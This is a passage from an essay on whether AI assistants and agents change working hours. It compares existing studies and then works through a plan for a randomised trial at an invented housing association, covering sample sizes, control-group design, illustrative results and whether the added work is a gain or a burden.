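| Jiang and colleagues | US workers outside the technology industry, 2022–2023 | More and less exposed occupations, before and after ChatGPT | 3.75 more hours of work a week |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 occupations, to December 2024 | Users and non-users, before and after ChatGPT | Recorded hours changed by less than 2 percent |
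| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* | Korean workers, mid-2025 | Users' own estimates, with and without AI | 3.8 percent of working time saved, 1.3 points more leisure at work |
| Blank and colleagues | US home computers, 2021–2024 | Households more and less likely to adopt ChatGPT | More leisure browsing, productive time unchanged |
| Tech Times UK, on ActivTrak | Office workers at 467 companies, 2026 | Users and non-users, no adjustment | Days 0.8 to 1.5 hours longer |

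The American diaries and the Danish payrolls conflict most sharply. Timing does not explain the conflict, because both cover the first year after ChatGPT's release and the Danish records continue for another year, when more people used chatbots. Unpaid work might explain it, because a salaried worker who answers email every evening adds hours to a time diary but not to payroll records. But if chatbots had added several unpaid hours to the Danish week, more Danish users would probably have reported additional work. Where employers were not promoting chatbots, 12 percent of users did.

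Collective agreements are common in Denmark, and Jiang and colleagues found smaller increases where workers could bargain. Danish employers may also find it harder, then, to lengthen the working week when a tool makes work faster. This could explain why the Danish effect is smaller, but not how so few American users could have added so many hours in 2023. The most likely explanation for most of the conflict is that the American estimate includes changes in office work unrelated to ChatGPT.

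The Danish and Korean results fit together more easily. A worker who stays for the contracted hours, does a few more tasks and takes slightly longer breaks would be consistent with both. The two surveys differ on how much of the saved time went into leisure, but the Danish survey asked people where the time had gone, while the Korean one asked for their hours and calculated leisure by subtraction. People may be reluctant to answer "breaks" to a direct question, even if the hours they report imply it.

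The home browsing study shows more leisure and the diaries show less, but both could be right. The diaries cover all leisure and compare people by occupation, while the browsing data cover only home computers and compare households by what they used to read online. For example, a person could spend fewer evenings with friends and more on a laptop.

Only the ActivTrak figures come from 2026, when many people had agents that could do whole tasks, but their comparison is the weakest. The studies with better comparisons end in 2025 or earlier and mostly concern chatbots. The American survey could ask whether each spell of work in the diary involved AI. Its respondents already account for the whole day, including unpaid work in the evening, and researchers would no longer have to guess from job titles who uses an assistant.

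## Designing a trial that can detect added work: a worked plan

Survey and payroll records leave some doubt about whether AI users would have worked longer anyway. An employer that has not yet handed out a new tool can remove that doubt by choosing at random who gets it. The example here is a housing association with 1,600 office staff in 160 teams of ten. The association and all its figures are invented. Its staff write case reports and letters to tenants, and nearly all of them already use a chatbot. The association is considering buying an agent that can read a case file and write the whole report, and it wants to know whether staff who get the agent will work fewer hours.

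### Outcomes to fix in advance

Before anyone gets the agent, the researchers write down what they will measure and how.

| Outcome | How the association records it |
|---|---|
| Total work time | Staff note when they start, stop and take breaks, every day for one randomly chosen week a month |
| Work outside normal hours | The same notes, including weekends and quick checks in the evening |
| Task counts by type | The case system's count of reports and letters, and a weekly log of intended and unplanned tasks |
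| Value | The share of tenants' cases settled within ten working days, and blind ratings of a sample of reports |
| Effort | A rating from 0 to 100 at the end of each recorded day |
| Colleagues' time | Hours spent checking and correcting other people's work, from the log |

Total work time is the primary outcome, and the association will judge the agent's effect on hours by this result alone. The other five outcomes help explain it. If the agent changed nothing and the researchers ran six independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent.

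The researchers also need a rule for extreme values, because a few 80-hour weeks can shift an average. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026), the registered plan for a trial at a large European bank, commits its researchers to choosing any adjustment without knowing which employees are in which group, so they can't pick the one that gives the result they hoped for.

To measure value, the association uses figures it already tracks instead of asking staff how much more they achieve with AI. METR considers the most severe problem with its own survey to be that people have difficulty with complex questions about quantities.

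### How many people the trial needs

The association decides that one hour a week is the smallest change worth detecting. Many of the savings people report are small, and their hours usually fall by less than they report. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*, the US Census Bureau found that 31 percent of workers who had used AI on the job in the previous week reported saving one to two hours, and 15 percent reported saving more than four.

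A standard rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 16 × s² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation of weekly hours and d is the change to detect. The 16 is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of size d. If s is 8 hours, detecting a change of one hour takes 16 × 64 ÷ 1 = 1,024 people per group, and the groups together would need more staff than the association has.

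Recording hours for a month before the trial reduces this number. Someone who worked 48 hours a week in April will probably work long weeks in June too, so the researchers can compare people who started from similar hours. If hours before and during the trial correlate at 0.7, the baseline accounts for 0.7² = 49 percent of the variance in hours during the trial, and the required number falls to 1,024 × 0.51 = 522.

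Randomising whole teams keeps most spillovers inside one group, but it again raises the required sample size, this time by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between the hours of people in the same team. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45.

| Design | People per group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Individual lottery, no baseline | 1,024 | 2,048 |
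| Individual lottery, baseline month | 522 | 1,044 |
| Team lottery, baseline month | 757 | 1,514 |

With 80 teams in each group, the association has 800 people per group, which is enough even if about 5 percent drop out. It should check the team correlation in the baseline month. If the correlation is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the trial would need 1,227 people per group, and with the staff available it could reliably detect only changes of about 1.3 hours or more.

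The recording method matters as much for sample size. Weekly hours had a standard deviation of 30.4 in the single-day American diaries that Jiang and colleagues used, so a trial based on such diaries would need about 14,800 people per group. That survey includes people without jobs, so a workplace trial would need fewer, but one diary day per person would still be far too little.

Outcomes other than hours can be even noisier. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied 4,867 developers, and their estimate of the gain in completed tasks still had a standard error of 10.3 points. Detecting a 10 percent gain as reliably as the association wants to detect a one-hour difference would require a standard error of about 3.6 points, which would take roughly 40,000 developers.

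### Why a pilot of 100 people cannot answer the question

Many employers would start with 100 volunteers and give the agent to 50 of them. Suppose the agent shortens the work week by one hour. Even with an individual lottery and a baseline month, the standard error would be about 1.14 hours, so the confidence interval would extend 2.2 hours on either side of the estimate.

The pilot would have about a 14 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect. About one time in five, it would show the agent adding to people's hours. A measured saving would have to be at least 2.2 hours, more than double the true saving, to count as significant. An employer that runs several small pilots and publicises the one that finds a significant saving will therefore exaggerate the effect every time.

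The association can still use a pilot to find out whether people fill in the log, how much their hours vary and whether the software works. It should not use the pilot to estimate the saving.

### Who can be the control group in 2026

The simplest control group would work without AI, but many people now refuse to, as METR found with its developers, one of whom compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone who has relied on AI for two years may also be slower without it than they were before they started, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

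Some jobs remain suitable for a trial whose control group works without AI. Lazer and colleagues found in summer 2026 that 55 percent of American workers used AI for their work less than once a month. But a rule against AI is hard to enforce. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an online experiment, estimated that 13 percent of its control group used AI anyway. It found direct evidence for 6 percent and inferred the other 7 percent from their behavior, because they left the page and then added a large block of words at once.

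As a result, AI use in the two groups differed by only about 70 percentage points. If the assistant saved each user an hour, the average saving in a trial with the same difference would be 0.7 hours. Detecting that would take about twice as many people (1 ÷ 0.7²) as detecting the full hour.

The association's staff already have a chatbot, so it has to randomise something else. Each option answers a different question.

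| What the lottery assigns | What the control group has | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| A newer tool | The present tool | The effect of upgrading |
| A larger usage allowance | A smaller allowance | The effect of more use, among people who would reach the limit |
| Training or encouragement | The same tool without it | The effect on people whose habits it changes |
| Alternate weeks with the tool | The same people in other weeks | The immediate effect, before colleagues and managers adjust |

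**Testing a newer tool** doesn't require anyone to give anything up, but the difference between tools may be small. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) compared AI models of different ages on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and estimated that each year of progress cut the time per task by about 10.7 percent. At that rate, a model one year newer would cut ten hours of AI-assisted work by 1.07 hours. If people filled 80 percent of the saved time with other work, their week would get 13 minutes shorter, and the trial would need more than 20 times as many people as one designed to detect an hour. METR's comparison of a newer and an older model found a 1.8-fold speed-up, which suggests that recent steps can be much larger, so an employer should test a big change of tool.

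The association could assign usage allowances by lottery, letting some teams run 200 agent tasks a month and others 20. Allowances already differ in practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), a study of people inspecting software specifications, the ChatGPT model that participants could use depended on their subscription and quota. Random assignment would let the association measure the effect of such differences, though not for people who never reach the lower limit. If only 40 percent of staff would exceed that limit, the average effect would be 40 percent of the effect on those people, and the trial would need about six times as many participants as it would if everyone exceeded it.

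**Training or encouragement.** Employers are already running large trials of this kind, but mostly to find out how people use AI.

- In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc. all had Microsoft Copilot. Pairs drawn at random learned a set way of using it together out loud, and then to treat it as a "thought partner". The others worked as they liked and had ordinary training. The researchers measured the quality of documents and people's opinions within a single day, which is too short for any change in workload.
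- Alfaro's plan divides about 10,000 bank employees at random into four equal groups, which get training, email reminders, both or neither. The main outcome is the number of messages they send to OpenAI's tools.
- *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 startups, in which some learned how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. Those firms found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and earned 1.9 times the revenue, while their demand for labour did not change. If the same number of people completed 12 percent more tasks, the time per task had to fall by about 11 percent just to keep their hours level.

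The bank trial includes researchers from BBVA and OpenAI. OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025) gives a saving of three hours per employee per week. Employees could report that saving whether they worked 37 hours a week or 43, so it doesn't show whether their total work fell. The bank could find out by also recording total hours. If its employees' hours varied as much as the housing association's, comparing the 5,000 employees with training to the 5,000 without would detect a change of about 19 minutes.

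Even that may be too coarse. If training turned 20 percent of staff into regular users and each of them saved an hour, the average change across all staff would be 12 minutes. Trained employees may also show nearby colleagues what they learned.

Each person can alternate weeks with and without the assistant, serving as their own control so that differences between people cancel out. Researchers call this a crossover design. In the specification study, half the participants used ChatGPT in the first session and half in the second, a week later, with a different document each time. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) describes a similar plan in which developers do one task with Copilot's suggestions and one without, with a 15-minute break between them and the order varied across four groups. With a correlation of 0.7 between a person's hours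 in the two conditions, the association would need about 310 people in total, compared with 1,044 for an individual lottery with a baseline month.

Breaks between conditions are meant to keep the first from affecting the second, but they can't stop people from planning ahead. Suppose the agent cuts a 40-hour week to 36. An employee who knows that the agent will be available again on Monday may put off three hours of reports, which take an hour and a half with the agent. The week without the agent then lasts 37 hours and the week with it 37.5, so the trial would show the agent adding half an hour of work, even though the average week has fallen from 40 hours to 37.25. Managers are also unlikely to order more reports because of a tool that is available only every other week, so the design would miss much of the task expansion.

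The association chooses to test the newer tool, the agent. Half the teams get it with a short training session, and the others keep the chatbot and get the agent six months later. The trial will measure the agent's effect on people who already have a chatbot, which is what the association needs to know for its decision.

### The calendar

1. In April, all 1,600 people record their hours and tasks. Nobody yet knows which teams will get the agent first.
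2. At the end of April, the researchers pair teams with similar hours and types of work and draw lots within each pair.
3. From May to October, everyone records one week a month and keeps the Monday and Friday task log, which now also shows who asked for each task.
4. In June and September, a random sample of 400 people also keep a full diary for two days, as a check on the notes.
5. In November, the researchers compare the two groups as the lottery formed them, including people who never opened the agent.

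Staff should fill in the records during paid time, because a low response rate can spoil even a large trial. The registration of *Creating AI Coworkers*, a trial with around 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams, gives an expected survey response rate of 10 to 20 percent. That is about 500 to 1,000 people, or at most about 500 in each half of the trial. The people who have no time to answer are also likely to be the ones whose workload has grown.

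### The results, and where four hours went

The table gives the average week of the two groups from May to October.

| Work | Teams with the chatbot | Teams with the agent | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | 6 at 60 minutes: 6 hours | 8 at 30 minutes: 4 hours | −2.0 |
| Letters to tenants | 24 at 15 minutes: 6 hours | 27 at 10 minutes: 4.5 hours | −1.5 |
| New kinds of task | None | 1.5 hours | +1.5 |
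| Checking colleagues' AI-assisted work | 1 hour | 2 hours | +1.0 |
| Everything else | 27 hours | 27 hours | 0 |
| Total | 40 hours | 39 hours | −1.0 |

On the old tasks, the agent would save 30 minutes on each of six reports and 5 minutes on each of 24 letters, for an expected saving of 3 + 2 = 5 hours. The week got only one hour shorter, so the rebound is 4/5, or 80 percent. Of the other four hours, 1.5 went to additional reports and letters, 1.5 to new kinds of task, and one to checking.

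The confidence interval for the change in total hours runs from 0.3 to 1.7 hours saved. If the expected saving is five hours, the rebound lies between 66 and 94 percent.

The split is less certain than the one-hour fall in total work time, which doesn't depend on how the time was divided among reports. Staff may have chosen easier cases for their two additional reports. If those took 15 minutes each and the original six took 35, the average would still be 30 minutes. But the agent would have saved only 2.5 hours on the original six, and the rebound would be 78 percent. The researchers can check by timing reports on cases like April's.

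The six-month average also hides a trend. Suppose the saving was 1.6 hours a week from May to July and 0.4 from August to October. In that case, the rebound rose from 68 to 92 percent as managers got used to faster reports. The estimate for each half of the trial is less precise than the estimate for the whole, so the rise may partly be chance, but the association should not budget for a saving of an hour a week next year.

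### Is the added work a gain or a burden?

An economist might answer that the rebound is good news. With the agent, an average employee could have done the old tasks and the additional checking in 36 hours a week, four fewer than before. Instead, employees worked one hour less and spent the other three on more reports, letters and new tasks. If they chose this freely, knowing how long the work would take, they valued the extra work at least as much as three hours of rest, so they are at least as well off as they would be working a 36-hour week.

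Cunningham and Whitfill's leisure version of this argument also gives an upper limit. The new tasks took 1.5 hours but would have taken 12 by hand. If all the work is valued at the time it would have taken without the agent, the gain is 4 hours on reports, 2.25 on letters and 10.5 on new tasks, or about 15.75 hours after subtracting the hour of checking. The gain is therefore worth between 4 and 15.75 hours of leisure a week. Most of that range comes from the new tasks, which nobody thought were worth 12 hours before.

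The lower limit holds only if employees chose the added work. According to the association's logs, managers asked for 1.5 of the three added hours. An employee who did only what managers asked for would have gone home 2.5 hours early, so the lower limit on the gain is 2.5 hours of leisure, not four.

EconoTimes reports that in an October 2026 poll of 1,068 full-time American workers with computer-based jobs, 46 percent of AI users said they were expected to handle more work since they had started using AI, and 5 percent said less. Among those who saved time, 39 percent finished earlier and 26 percent did additional tasks. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned the poll and did not weight the answers to match the workforce.

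Even work that people choose themselves may not benefit them, for at least three reasons.

Employees may be wrong about how long a task takes, as METR's early developers were. If an employee starts a tenant survey expecting it to take an hour a week, values it as much as 1.2 hours of rest and then spends 1.5 hours on it, they lose 0.3 hours a week by their own standards. Kwa adds that coding with AI can be fun, and expects such distortions to grow as the tools get faster. Examples of barely useful code at METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Kwa still assigns such work some value. If AI makes a task less than 25 times as fast and people choose it over their ordinary work, each hour the task would have taken by hand should be worth at least 4 percent as much as an hour of ordinary work. But that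 reasoning also assumes that people choose sensibly.

Employees who take on extra work may be competing with each other. Suppose two employees want the same promotion, and each writes five more hours of reports a week to impress the manager. Each is right to do so given what the other does, but neither gains an advantage and both lose five hours of rest. Work that people take on voluntarily can still wear them out. *Study*, a heise online article on Ranganathan and Ye's research, describes fatigue, poorer decisions and burnout as risks.

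The benefits may also go to somebody else. If tenants get answers sooner, the added reports may be worth writing, but the employee who writes them may not be better off.

The association can tell these cases apart by asking a few questions about each added task in the Friday log and comparing the answers with its other outcomes.

| Who chose the work | What else the trial finds | Likely reading |
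|---|---|---|
| The employee | Effort is no higher and somebody uses the result | A gain |
| The employee | The work takes much longer than they think | A mistaken belief about speed |
| The employee | They would prefer the whole team, themselves included, to do less of it | Competition with colleagues |
| The manager | Tenants get a better service, but effort or evening work rises | A gain for tenants that the staff pay for |
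| Nobody, as with correcting a colleague's draft | Reports are no better | A cost |

The researchers can identify competition with the question about the whole team, because it removes the fear of falling behind. To test for mistaken beliefs, they can show people their logged times and see whether they keep doing the task.

Wellbeing ratings are useful only when compared with the control group's. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees and found that frequent AI use was linked to more burnout where employers had no clear strategy for AI, but the relationship tended to reverse where they had one. Employers with a clear strategy may simply be better managed in other ways, so the association should also record whether managers have told their teams what the saved time is for.

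Suppose the association finds that teams with the agent settled 78 percent of cases within ten days, compared with 70 percent in the control teams. End-of-day effort was 2 points higher in the teams with the agent, too small a difference to rule out chance, and work outside normal hours was 15 minutes a week higher. Employees had chosen most of the new tasks themselves, but only about half of the resulting surveys and charts had a reader. Blind ratings of the reports did not improve.

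On these figures, the agent clearly helps tenants and helps staff a little, since they work an hour less a week but do more of their work in the evening. The 1.5 hours of additional reports and letters are worth keeping if the association can show that they sped up the cases. About half of the 1.5 hours of new tasks looks like Cadillac work. The additional hour of checking is the first thing to reduce, for example by making whoever uses the agent check a report before sending it.

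When the remaining teams get the agent in November, the association can draw lots again. Half of all the teams would keep the number of reports at the April level for six months, and the other half would let managers order as many as they like. If hours fell by four a week in the teams with a fixed number of reports and by one in the others, the managers' orders would account for three hours of the rebound, and the association could decide whether the faster service was worth that much of its employees' time.
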